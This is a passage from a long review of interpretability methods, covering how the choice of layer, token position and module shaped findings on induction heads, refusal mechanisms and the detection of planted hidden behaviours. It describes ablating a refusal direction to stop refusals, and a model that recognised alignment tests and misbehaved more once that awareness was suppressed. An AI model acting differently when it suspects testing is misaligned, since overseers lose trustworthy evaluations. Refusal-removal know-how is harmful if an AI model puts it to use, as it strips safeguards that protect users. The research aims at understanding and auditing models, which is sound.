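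But the same essay allows researchers to choose the test after they have seen the finding. Someone who can pick from many tests will probably find one that the finding passes, and then the forking paths have only moved to a later stage. Gelman defends exploration on the condition that researchers follow more than one path, since "The mistake is to choose just one". He recommends running many reasonable comparisons and analysing them together. For the researcher who steers a 32-layer chatbot at layer 14, that would mean steering at every layer and publishing all 32 results instead of only one. Gelman also dislikes the sequence in which a few exploratory plots lead to a "main analysis", because people forget that the main analysis is exploratory too.

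### Large effects in many models

Selection can make noise look impressive, but only to a limited extent. On a string of 128 random tokens, a head that spread its attention evenly would put about 0.5% of it on the right token. The strongest induction head in Gemma 2 2B has a score of 94%. Picking the highest-scoring of 208 ordinary heads would not produce a score close to that.

The same result in dozens of models is even harder to explain away. Olsson and colleagues judged it "highly improbable" that induction heads and better use of context would keep appearing together by chance. They also tested a prediction by altering the architecture so that each position automatically carried some information about the previous token. One-layer models never form induction heads on their own, because no earlier layer can supply that information. With the change, one-layer models learned to use context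 much better and deeper models did so earlier in training, which a lucky choice of head could not have produced.

Such evidence rules out luck better than it rules out a wrong interpretation. Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, even in large models. They acknowledged that they had ablated heads only in smaller models, and that both changes might have another cause, such as the model learning to combine its layers.

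In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested the broader claim in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact code for the task that a prompt's examples illustrate. If a prompt lists countries and their capitals, the code stands for something like "give the capital". Each test prompt had ten solved examples and one new question. To avoid double dipping, they used one set of tasks to find the function-vector heads and other tasks to measure the effect of removing those heads.

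Ablating the function-vector heads sharply reduced accuracy. Ablating induction heads also reduced it somewhat, but most of that drop disappeared when heads that were also among the top 2% of function-vector heads were left intact. In models with more than a billion parameters, the remaining drop was about the same as from ablating random heads. Many function-vector heads start out as induction heads during training and change later, which may help explain why the two were easy to confuse.

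The studies reached different conclusions mainly because they used "in-context learning" to mean different things. Olsson and colleagues measured how prediction improves over a long text, while Yin and Steinhardt measured how well a model picks up a task from examples. In models with more than 345 million parameters, induction heads matter more than function-vector heads for the first measure. Critics can fairly say that the choice of metric determined which mechanism looked most important. Defenders can reply that the evidence for induction heads themselves still stands, and only the claim about their wider role has narrowed.

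Replication across models is a good defence of induction heads, but most published circuits have not yet been replicated this way. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that most circuit studies examine a single model, often at a single point in its training. When researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 small, they typically don't know whether GPT-2 medium has it too, or whether it would appear again if they retrained GPT-2 small from a different random start.

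### The same kind of head in different places

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asked what stays the same when developers retrain a model from a different random start, or seed. He used Pythia, a family of open models built for studying training, and took nine seeds of each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. He looked for 1-back heads, which attend to the immediately preceding token, as the first head in an induction circuit does. He gave the models sentences from ten stories at 16 points in training. For a sentence of *n* tokens, a head's score was

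(A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(*n*, *n* − 1)) / (*n* − 1),

where A(*i*, *j*) is the share of its attention that the head at position *i* gives to position *j*.

Strong 1-back attention consistently emerged at around training step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens, and a single curve explained 95% of the variation in the strongest head's score across all sizes and seeds. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and reached higher scores. Selection may account for part of these differences, because Trott tracked the strongest head in each model, and the 410-million-parameter model has 384 heads, compared with 48 in the 70-million-parameter one.

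Location was less consistent than timing. In the smallest model, the heads tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Across model sizes, there was some sign of a peak in the middle layers, but no reliable position. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so head 5 in one model does not correspond to head 5 in another. Unlike the location results, the timing results also held up under other ways of measuring 1-back attention.

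Trott's study supports the claim that training repeatedly produces a certain kind of head, but not that the head always appears in the same place. Someone looking for it in a new model should therefore test every layer for its behaviour, not just the layer where an earlier paper found it. Architecture may also affect where heads appear. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) describes a model whose heads read from a shared, compressed version of the earlier text. All five of its induction heads are in layer 12, whereas earlier work found them spread over several layers. Trott measured only where heads attend and did not ablate them, so heads that look alike in his data could still affect the output differently.

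### Useful without being complete

Some defenders accept that targeted studies give partial explanations and don't see this as a failing. Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, want to judge research by whether it helps people make concrete decisions outside interpretability. The discovery of induction heads does well by that standard. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits it with improvements to state space models, an alternative to attention that compresses earlier text into a running memory. The designers of those models did not need to know exactly how much of in-context learning induction heads explain.

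Google DeepMind's team has gone furthest in this direction. It has largely replaced its old goal of reverse-engineering whole networks with solving specific safety problems. Neel Nanda began his talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, with a case from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, showed a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's alignment tests, down from earlier rates, but it had also become good at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that "Partial understanding sufficed" in this case, where nobody had a full account of how the model recognises a test.

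Critics can point to selection here too. Several steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested but didn't make it attempt blackmail, one of the behaviours of interest, so Lindsey's team kept experimenting. The 8% figure therefore depends partly on which vector they chose. It may be too low, because the vector removed only part of the model's awareness of being tested, or too high, if the vector itself pushed the model towards bad behaviour. The DeepMind team raises the second possibility but thinks it unlikely here.

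Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied to the DeepMind team in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares a fix that nobody understands to changing a program's settings until it works again, with no idea when it will next break. He thinks a full understanding matters most when a model's behaviour can't settle a question, such as whether it may be scheming. But he concedes that every current method scores zero on the strongest existing tests of an explanation. One commenter on the essay doubts that full understanding is possible, because a researcher would have to show that no hidden structure in the model invalidates the explanation. The critics of targeted search share this worry but conclude that researchers should claim less.

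Judging work by its usefulness also creates a selection effect. According to *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, work survives if it performs well enough against simpler methods, whether or not it produces any understanding.

The pragmatic position is sound as long as the researcher claims only what the task requires. If removing one direction from a model's activations stops it from refusing, an attacker has a working tool, whether or not the model has other mechanisms for refusal. But a developer who wants to make refusals robust needs to know about those other mechanisms, and a successful attack reveals little about them.

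### Where the two sides disagree about the facts

Defenders and critics disagree about how typical induction heads are. Their behaviour is simple and closely tied to next-token prediction, the training objective. Researchers can also test for it precisely with random tokens, while refusal has no comparably precise test. Defenders expect findings about other mechanisms to replicate just as well with the same effort, but critics suspect that induction heads, the field's best-known success, were an unusually easy case.

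They also disagree about how much of a behaviour lies outside the parts researchers find first. The DeepMind team believes that networks have some legible structure that contains the main factors behind a behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Critics expect to find several main parts, any one of which researchers could mistake for the whole mechanism. Wang's results are mixed, since five heads accounted for most of the copying in GPT-2 small but almost none of it in GPT-2 medium.

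The two sides also disagree about how reliably later tests expose a bad guess. Yin and Steinhardt corrected the broad claim about induction heads nearly three years after it was made, and their correction depended on a different metric. Defenders would say this is how science normally works, while critics would ask how often researchers test heads on a broader range of text, and how many heads would keep their reported roles if they did.

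## Refusal: how layer, token position and module changed the explanation

Developers train chatbots to refuse requests for help with things like phishing scams. Since 2024, different researchers have traced this behaviour to a single direction in the residual stream, a pair of directions, a few attention heads, a small share of MLP neurons, a block of middle layers and the last MLPs in the network. Many of them studied open models from the same few families, so differences between models are unlikely to explain all of the disagreement. The researchers looked at different layers, token positions and modules (the attention or MLP part of a layer), and they also measured different things.

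### One direction from a grid of candidates

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They started with 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and calculated each candidate direction by subtracting the average activity on the harmless set from the average on the harmful set.

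Arditi and colleagues looked for a refusal direction at every layer, but only at the formatting tokens after the user's instruction, because they wanted to know how the model formulates its response. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and five such tokens, which gives 160 candidate directions, none of them from the words of the request.

To compare the candidates, they needed a quick measure of refusal. Each model tends to begin its refusals with the same one or two tokens, such as the "I" of "I cannot". They added up the probability *P* that the model's answer would start with one of these tokens and calculated

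refusal score = log(*P* / (1 − *P*)),

which is positive when a refusal is the more likely opening. Using a second set of 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions, they picked the candidate with the largest effect on this score for harmful instructions. The winner also had to make the model refuse harmless instructions when they added it, without disturbing its behaviour in other ways. Finally, it had to come from the first 80% of the layers. A direction near the output might do little more than promote the word "I", and they wanted something more general. In Llama 3 8B, this last rule leaves 130 candidates.

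In all 13 models, removing the chosen direction made the model refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list three benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be "dangerous and potentially harmful". The final tests used instructions that had played no part in choosing the direction, so double dipping does not explain the result.

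The best layer and token position varied across the 13 models. The best position was the last token in nine models, the second to last in one and the fifth from the end in three. The best layer ranged from about a quarter of the way through the network in Llama 2 70B to more than three quarters in Qwen 72B. Even the two sizes of the Yi model had different best positions. A researcher who used one layer and one position for all 13 models would probably have found a weaker effect in some of them.

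Later researchers have reused both the procedure and its results. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) also covers all layers but only the final formatting tokens. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) measures at the last token in Qwen3 8B and the fifth from the end in Llama 3.1 8B, the same positions that Arditi and colleagues' search had selected in older Qwen models and Llama 3, respectively. Reusing a position saves effort, but whatever the first search left out remains unexamined.

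The choice of prompts also limited the explanation. Arditi and colleagues filtered their validation and test sets, removing harmful instructions the model was unlikely to refuse and harmless ones it was likely to refuse. This makes sense in a study of refusal, but it means "harmful" and "refused" describe almost the same prompts. A direction that separates the two groups could represent either property, and the reply about yoga fits both. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger", and described the paper as more of an existence proof than a careful study of how to extract the direction.

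### The last token of the request

Prompts that involve only harmfulness or only refusal can show which of the two a direction represents. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used harmful instructions that a model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused. In chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, they compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting. Both positions can receive information from the whole request.

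Zhao and colleagues note that researchers conventionally read only the last token of the prompt. They added the earlier position after noticing that the formatting tokens between the two positions seemed to affect whether a model refused, so this choice also depended on what they had already observed.

Their grouping test began with ordinary cases, which were harmful instructions that the model refused and harmless ones that it accepted. At each position and layer, they found the centre of each group's activity, then checked which centre the unusual prompts were closer to. A harmful instruction that the model accepted should sit near the refused harmful ones if the position encodes harmfulness, and near the accepted harmless ones if it encodes refusal.

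In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues found the first pattern at the last token of the instruction and the second at the last token of the prompt. They also checked the tokens between these two and just before them, averaging over the middle layers. They found that only the last token of the instruction grouped both kinds of unusual prompt by harmfulness in every model. In Llama 3, Arditi and colleagues' search selected the very next token for the refusal direction.

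Grouping alone does not prove that the last token of the prompt encodes refusal. A model might accept a harmful instruction because it misclassified the instruction as harmless. That instruction would then group with the harmless ones even if the last token's position encoded only harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues raised this objection themselves and tested it by steering.

Researchers took a harmfulness direction from the last token of the instruction and a refusal direction from the last token of the prompt. In Llama 2, the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, which means they were nearly perpendicular. Yet adding either one to the activations for harmless instructions made the models refuse. A researcher who measured only how often the models refused could have called both of them refusal directions.

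To tell the harmfulness and refusal directions apart, Zhao and colleagues devised a task in which recognising harm means answering yes. After each instruction they added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For a request about making a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed this to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For a request about making a bomb, the model normally answered "Certainly". Reversing the harmfulness direction changed this to "No", and so did adding the refusal direction.

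The evidence is strongest for the harmfulness direction, because it pushed the model towards "Certainly", the opposite of what a direction that merely promoted refusals would do. The results for the refusal direction are harder to interpret, because "No" is both the correct answer about the cake and a word that expresses refusal. A direction that simply promoted "No" would leave the cake answer unchanged even if the model's assessment of harm changed. The bomb result suggests that the refusal direction does promote "No". This supports Zhao and colleagues' view that it triggers words of refusal, but it weakens the cake result as evidence that the assessment stayed the same. According to a reply to a reader's question in an online discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, without the fixed answers the model sometimes ignores the added question and declines to answer, and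 sometimes outputs something like "No".

Looking at a new token position only partly explains why Zhao and colleagues reached a different conclusion. Arditi and colleagues did not include the last token of the instruction in their search, so they could not have found a direction there. But including it might not have changed which direction they chose, since they selected for the effect on refusal. Zhao and colleagues also needed prompts that were harmful but accepted, or harmless but refused, and a test in which harmfulness and refusal led to different answers.

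### Heads, neurons, layers and cones

Other researchers looked for the components of the network responsible for safe behaviour, and most of them examined only one kind of component. In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) searched for individual attention heads because earlier safety research had tended to overlook attention. Disabling a single head in Llama 2 7B made the model respond to 16 times more harmful queries, although that head contains a tiny fraction of the model's parameters. They concluded that attention heads work mainly as "feature extractors for safety", and found that models fine-tuned from the same base model shared some of these safety heads.

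Chu, Sun and Weng, in *How to Make LLMs Safer?*, also studied attention but divided the heads' roles differently. They report "detection heads", which respond strongly to harmful prompts, and "refusal heads", which make the model more likely to refuse a request. Because they searched only attention heads, they could not show whether MLPs contribute more than heads to either function.

*Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen et al., 2024) looked at single neurons in the MLPs instead, and attributed much of the models' safe behaviour to a small share of those neurons. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (Li et al.) looked at whole layers, and identified a continuous block near the middle of the network as crucial for distinguishing malicious requests from ordinary ones.

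These three kinds of answer are compatible up to a point, since a layer contains both heads and neurons, but the unit of search still determined the form of the answer. A search over neurons cannot identify a head, and a search over layers cannot show whether attention or the MLP was responsible. This matters to a developer who wants to protect the parts important to refusal while retraining a model for another purpose, because each study would give them a different list.

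Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, returned to directions in the residual stream but searched for them in another way. They used optimisation to find directions that affect refusal, rather than subtracting one average from another. They found several, and also found what they call concept cones. A cone contains every direction that can be made by mixing a few basic ones in non-negative amounts:

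*r* = *a*₁*r*₁ + *a*₂*r*₂ + … + *a*ₖ*r*ₖ, where every *a* is at least 0.

There can be a whole cone of directions, each able to control refusal. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) cites this result as a challenge to the view that a single direction controls refusal.

Different prompts can also produce different refusal directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes 11, each from a different split of the data. The researchers used each direction to steer the model on 25 harmful prompts that it already refused. Another language model then sorted the resulting refusals into five types, such as saying that it is unable to do what the user asked. The most common type varied by direction. A researcher who recorded only whether the model refused would see little difference among the 11.

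### Attention and MLPs in the same models

In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) directly compared attention and MLPs at every layer in 18 pairs of models. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and had 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each pair consisted of a base model, trained mainly to predict text, and the chat model its developer made by training it further.

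To measure recognition of harm, the researchers trained a probe on the vector that each module adds to the residual stream. They scored the probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Averaged over the layers, the AUC was higher for attention than for MLPs in all 36 models, and the gap was widest in the early layers.

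Probes could also detect harmfulness from the MLPs' output, so Weng and colleagues tested whether each module added anything new. They trained probes on the residual stream just before and just after each module's output was added. Early attention made harmful and harmless prompts easier to separate. The MLPs made almost no difference or slightly reduced the separation, perhaps because the residual stream already contained the information they carried.

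To measure refusal, they converted the residual stream into scores for output tokens at each intermediate point, as if the network ended there. If *z* is a token's score, the evidence for refusal at that point is

*E* = log(sum of e^*z* over refusal tokens) − log(sum of e^*z* over compliance tokens).

Weng and colleagues measured how much *E* changed when each module's output was added to the residual stream. They defined a module's contribution as the average change in *E* on harmful prompts minus the average change on harmless ones. For example, an MLP that raises *E* by an average of 3 on harmful prompts and 1 on harmless ones contributes 2. Summed over all layers, the MLPs contributed more than attention in all 18 chat models, and their largest contributions came near the end of the network.

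The further training that produced the chat models raised the MLPs' total contribution to refusal in all 18 pairs of base and chat models. Harmfulness, however, was already readable in the base models and did not become systematically easier to read.

A researcher who studied only attention in these models would have found information about harm in the early layers and could have shown that it affects refusal. When Weng and colleagues copied the output of selected attention layers from harmful prompts into runs on harmless ones, Gemma 4 12B's refusals rose from 14 to 58 out of 100. The researcher could reasonably have concluded that attention controls refusal. Since harmfulness was just as readable in the base models, the researcher might also have concluded that safety training had changed little.

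Studying only the MLPs would have led to a different explanation. Harmfulness was also readable in the MLPs' output, and their contribution to refusal grew with training in every pair. From these results alone, a researcher could easily have concluded that the MLPs both detect harm and produce the refusal, and that training had created most of the mechanism.

Weng and colleagues tested the connection between the two modules by repeating the Gemma experiment and, after copying in the attention output, restoring the original output of selected later MLPs. Refusals fell from 58 back to 16. In Qwen3 8B, copying in the attention output raised refusals from 11 to 39, and restoring the MLPs brought them back to 14. In a further comparison on held-out prompts, restoring MLPs undid 27% to 83% of the change in refusal evidence across three models. Restoring attention at the same layers undid at most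 19% and sometimes made the change larger.

The connection was much weaker in Qwen3.5 9B, where restoring the MLPs undid only 19% of the change in one direction and 11% in the other. The exact choice of MLPs also made little difference on harmless prompts in Gemma 4 12B, where a random set of later MLPs undid 74% of the change, compared with 82% for the chosen set. The results support a general route from attention to later MLPs in some models, but they don't establish which exact layers are involved.

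The measure of refusal also depends on which tokens count as refusal. Weng and colleagues repeated the comparison in three models with four different token lists, one of them modelled on Arditi and colleagues' choice. The MLPs contributed more than attention in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and list. The exception was Qwen3 8B with a longer list, which was drawn from the model's own answers and included tokens such as "request" and "illegal". In that model, the MLPs scored 16.7 and attention −1.9 with the main list, while the MLPs scored 7.2 and attention 7.7 with the longer one. The pattern is fairly robust, but anyone who had studied only that model with that list would have concluded that attention contributed more.

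All four lists share a more basic limitation, because each measures whether the residual stream already favours certain output words. An early layer could prepare a refusal in a form that does not yet resemble those words and so score low, which probably biases the lists towards late layers. Arditi and colleagues excluded the last fifth of the network for a related reason, since they did not want a direction tied to particular words. In Weng and colleagues' chat models, the final quarter typically supplied 64% of the MLPs' positive contributions to refusal. Both teams had sensible reasons for their choices, but Arditi and colleagues had excluded much of the region where Weng and colleagues found the largest contributions.

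The text around a request also affected the result. The final quarter of the network supplied 64% of the MLPs' contribution in the chat models but only 23% in the base models. This difference may reflect further training, formatting or both, because only the chat models had received their usual formatting. When Weng and colleagues gave six pairs of models identical text and measured both models at the same token, the MLPs' total contribution was still larger in all six chat models, but the final quarter's share was higher in only two. The evidence that training increases the MLPs' contribution is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it shifts that contribution to later layers.

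Token position mattered again in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In six of these models, a probe could detect harmfulness throughout the reasoning. The MLPs' contribution to refusal stayed small at the three points sampled within the reasoning, then jumped just before the first word of the answer. A researcher who measured only during the reasoning could have concluded that the MLPs had little to do with refusal.

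### Rival mechanisms or stages of one process

The studies differ in location, but they also differ in what they count as a mechanism.

| Study | Where it looked | Mechanism reported |
|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | Residual stream at every layer, after the instruction | One direction that controls refusal |
| Zhao and colleagues | Residual stream at the last token of the instruction and of the prompt | Separate directions for harmfulness and refusal |
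| Zhou and colleagues | Attention heads | A few heads that extract safety features |
| Chu and colleagues | Attention heads | Detection heads and refusal heads |
| Chen and colleagues | MLP neurons | A small share of safety neurons |
| Li and colleagues | Whole layers | A block of middle layers |
| Wollschläger and colleagues | Residual stream, searched by optimisation | Several directions, and cones of directions |
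| *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* | Residual stream, with 11 splits of the data | 11 directions that produce different types of refusal |
| Weng and colleagues | Attention and MLPs at every layer | Attention carries information about harm, and late MLPs write the refusal |

Many of these findings could describe different stages of one process, in which attention collects information about harm from the request, the middle layers turn it into a signal to refuse, and late MLPs turn that signal into words. Arditi and colleagues' own results fit this picture. They found that in Qwen 1.8B, the eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction at the end of the prompt normally attend to the instruction.

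Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the order of the stages. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Yeo and colleagues separated features for particular kinds of harm from features common to all refusals. When they suppressed the harm features, the refusal features weakened. The suppression rate was 0.48 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.51 in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.05 and 0.19 for random features.

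Yeo and colleagues' results are good evidence that information about harm feeds into refusal, but their search depended on earlier work. They considered only features close to a refusal direction found by a method similar to Arditi and colleagues'. Without that restriction, their method often returned irrelevant features, because it relied on the contrast between two output tokens. They also studied only the residual stream, so their results do not show which module was responsible for the effect.

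Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, found a similar sequence in Sarvam-30B, a model for English and major Indian languages. Its mixture-of-experts design replaces most MLPs with a large set of smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The researchers took a harm direction from the input and a refusal direction from the point where the model reached its verdict. The two were close to perpendicular at every layer. Adding the harm direction at layer 10 for every token the model generated made it refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously accepted, but only 4% of harmless ones.

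Adding the same direction during a single pass through the network made refusal tokens more likely at layer 10, but the increase faded over the next few layers and was gone by the output. A researcher who tried only this intervention would have concluded that the harm direction has little influence on refusal.

Kompella and Mahajan traced the final refusal mainly to the experts in the last layer, while attention in that layer opposed it. When they repeated the analysis in a second mixture-of-experts model, attention had almost no role according to one method, but according to another it opposed refusal about as strongly as the experts supported it.

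This opposition may help reconcile Chu and colleagues' refusal heads with Weng and colleagues' finding that attention contributes little to refusal overall. Weng and colleagues added up the effects of whole attention layers, and in the chat models the negative contributions were typically about 1.2 times as large as the positive ones. Some heads may therefore promote refusal strongly while others cancel their effect, and neither would be visible in a total for the whole module.

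Other results also favour the view that recognising harm and refusing are separate stages. Zhao and colleagues found that training a model to accept harmful instructions barely changed its internal signal of harmfulness, as one would expect if the stages are separate. Zhong and Li concluded that a model's persona can block a refusal in the late layers, after earlier layers have computed the signal for it. Some developers already use this distinction. Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal to detect dangerous requests, and *HARC* (2026) describes a training method that ties the harmfulness and refusal directions together so that a model is more likely to refuse when it detects harm.

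Almost any component can be assigned to some stage after the fact, so a plausible sequence is not enough evidence. Interventions that change an early stage and measure a later one are better evidence. These interventions worked well in several models, but the link between attention and MLPs was weak in Qwen3.5 9B. In Sarvam-30B, the direction taken from the verdict produced refusals in at most one of five trials, whereas Arditi and colleagues' directions worked in all 13 of their models. Five trials are too few to show whether the architecture, the position or chance was responsible for the difference.

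The findings on refusal partly support the critics of targeted search. Researchers who looked in different places reported different mechanisms, and several of those mechanisms passed a causal test. But the critics also predicted that disabling one mechanism would leave other routes to the same behaviour, and Arditi and colleagues sharply reduced refusal by intervening on a single direction. Defenders can fairly count this as evidence that the direction is central, but it does not show that the direction fully explains refusal, because breaking any necessary step in a sequence stops the behaviour.

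Arditi and colleagues and Wollschläger and colleagues both searched the residual stream for directions that control refusal, but the first team reported one direction and the second reported several. Distinguishing between stages of the model's computation does not settle how many there are. Arditi and colleagues subtracted one average activation from another, which gives exactly one vector at each layer and token position, and then kept only the best vector for each model. This method could not establish that there was only one refusal direction, although their experiments showed that one can be enough to control refusal.

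## Detecting hidden behaviours: how much the chosen layer matters

Unlike a researcher studying a known behaviour such as refusal, an auditor checking a model for hidden behaviours doesn't know what to look for or whether there is anything to find. If the auditor reads an unsuitable layer and finds nothing, they may wrongly conclude that the model is safe. Critics of targeted search predict that moving a detector to another equally defensible layer will often change the result.

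Researchers can test this by training a model to have a specific hidden quirk. They call such a model a model organism, by analogy with the fruit flies and mice used in biology. Because they know what the quirk is, they can measure how well a detection method finds it.

### Sixty-one models with planted quirks

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained 61 model organisms from two small open models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. Each organism has one of three harmless quirks. Some give false advice about baking cakes, such as setting the oven to 450°F. Others favour Italian dishes in conversations about food, and the rest bring up submarines when discussing military subjects.

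Each quirk was trained into the models using seven methods. One method mixed examples of the quirk into a larger stage of general training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The other six added the quirk afterwards, using pairs of answers, sample conversations or invented documents, each with or without an equal amount of unrelated text. Three quirks, seven methods and two base models give 42 organisms. The other 19 repeat some of these with reshuffled or regenerated training data.

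A quirk that appears more often might be easier to detect, so Szablewski and colleagues tuned the training until organisms with the same quirk showed it at similar rates. In the OLMo organisms, the rates on relevant prompts averaged about 28% for cakes, 12% for Italian food and 77% for submarines.

They then tried to detect the quirks with four methods. In the main tests, they compared each organism's internal activity with that of a model without the quirk, so that the methods detected mostly what the training had changed.

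- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in plain English about another model's internal activity.
- Activation steering, in this study, adds the average difference between the two models' activity back into the organism, which exaggerates the effect of the training on what it writes.
- The logit lens converts one layer's activity into scores for output tokens, as Weng and colleagues did to measure refusal.
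- The Jacobian lens does the same, but corrects for how later layers would change the activity.

For oracles and steering, a language model that hadn't been told the quirk guessed it from the results. For the two lenses, a judge model that knew the quirk picked the relevant tokens, and the score was the share of probability on those tokens. The lens scores therefore measure whether the evidence is present, but not whether an auditor would recognise it.

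The training method made a large difference, even though the quirks appeared at similar rates. Oracles and steering usually did worst, or nearly worst, on organisms that had learned the quirk during the larger training stage. Szablewski and colleagues trained 96 more models, most of them to imitate the organisms' answers. Oracles led to the right quirk 41% of the time in the organisms but only 16% in their imitators. An auditor could therefore fail because of how a model acquired its quirk, whichever layer they read.

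### Results at different layers

OLMo 2 1B has 16 layers, numbered 0 to 15. Szablewski and colleagues applied steering and the lenses at a middle layer (7) and the last two layers (14 and 15). They used oracles only at layers 7 and 14.

To estimate how high a logit lens score could be by chance, Szablewski and colleagues scored organisms for the wrong quirk, for example by counting food words in a model with the submarine quirk, and used these scores to set a noise floor. At layer 7, the scores for cakes and Italian food never rose above this floor. Some submarine scores did, but the researchers describe them as roughly ten times lower than at layers 14 and 15. In their detailed figures, the gap ranges from about 8 to about 1,600 times. The table gives the average share of the logit lens's probability on submarine-related tokens. It leaves out organisms trained on documents because their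 ordinary answers revealed the quirk.

| How the OLMo organism learned the submarine quirk | Layer 7 | Layer 14 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the larger training stage | 0.005% | 1.2% | 3.4% |
| Pairs of answers and unrelated text | 0.02% | 7.3% | 9.5% |
| Pairs of answers only | 0.03% | 10.1% | 20.8% |
| Conversations and unrelated text | 0.05% | 0.8% | 16.2% |
| Conversations only | 0.04% | 0.3% | 68.7% |

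Even the choice between two neighbouring layers mattered. The organism trained only on conversations had the lowest score at layer 14 and the highest at layer 15. A researcher would have concluded that this training hid the quirk best if they read only layer 14, but worst if they read only layer 15.

Layer 7 may still contain information about the quirk despite its low scores, since the logit lens probably favours late layers, as in the work on refusal. Oracles worked well at both layers 7 and 14, although their scores often differed greatly between the two and neither layer was consistently better. Steering worked considerably better at layer 7 for Italian food and at the later layers for submarines, so no single layer suited every method and quirk.

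These results support the critics' prediction, most clearly for the logit lens. But the model organisms are small, their quirks are harmless, and two or three layers are too few to show how quickly performance changes across the network.

### Scoring the best of three layers

For their headline scores, Szablewski and colleagues reported only the best layer for each organism, out of two layers for oracles and three for the other methods. The scores therefore don't show how results differed between layers.

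Suppose a method identifies an Italian food quirk 60% of the time at layer 7, 20% at layer 14 and 10% at layer 15. For a submarine quirk, the figures are 10%, 20% and 60%. Best-of-three scoring, which takes the best layer for each quirk, gives the method 60% for both. An auditor who used the same layer for both quirks would average only 35% at layer 7 or layer 15, and 20% at layer 14.

Best-layer scoring is fair when researchers know the quirk and want to compare methods at their best. A method that needs a late layer shouldn't rank below one that works in the middle just because both were tested in the middle. The comparison is fairest when every method is tested at the same number of layers. If a method's true accuracy is 40% at every layer and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard error of 5 percentage points, the highest measured accuracy will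 average about 43% across two layers and about 44% across three.

The score is misleading as a forecast of how an auditor would do, because an auditor doesn't know the quirk and so can't tell which layer gave the right answer. They could read all three layers, but might then have three different guesses. If they can check each guess, this is less of a problem. Someone who suspects a fixation on submarines can ask the model about famous battles and count the submarines. In the example, if success at each layer is independent, the chance that at least one of the three guesses is right is

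1 − (0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.71,

which is higher than the headline score of 60%. Best-layer scoring is therefore too pessimistic for quirks that are easy to check. It is too optimistic for a behaviour that appears only under a condition the auditor can't guess, because they have no simple way to reject the wrong answers.

Taking the maximum can also turn noise into a finding. With the logit lens, the OLMo organism that learned the Italian food quirk during the larger training stage had the highest headline score of the seven with that quirk. Szablewski and colleagues mention it as an exception to their finding that this kind of training tends to make quirks harder to detect. But its score came from layer 7, where they report that no Italian food score rose above the noise floor. The organism ranked second at layer 14 and sixth at layer 15, so the exception may not be real. They acknowledge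 that their confidence intervals for the oracles do not account for the choice of layer.

*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measures this problem in models that analyse electrical recordings of the brain. Across 36 comparisons, choosing the layer on separate data instead of the test data lowered the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 at most. In nine comparisons, a middle layer had appeared to beat the model's output only because researchers chose it on the test data. Choosing a layer this way is the same error in language models, though the figures may differ.

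Some researchers fix the layer in advance instead of picking the best one afterwards. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models with hidden behaviours, gives its auditing agent the activation oracle at layer 40 and the logit lens at layer 50. This is closer to a real audit, since nobody uses the answer to pick the layer, but a failure could mean that the method doesn't work or that the layer was wrong. Szablewski and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders on Gemma organisms at layer 22 only. Just one of 12 organisms scored above the noise floor in the main test, and they can't tell whether another layer would have worked better.

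### Deception probes and the two-thirds rule

Developers want to use probes to detect when a model is lying, including in ways they have never seen before. They have to choose a layer to probe using the examples of lying they already have, and hope that it also works for new ones.

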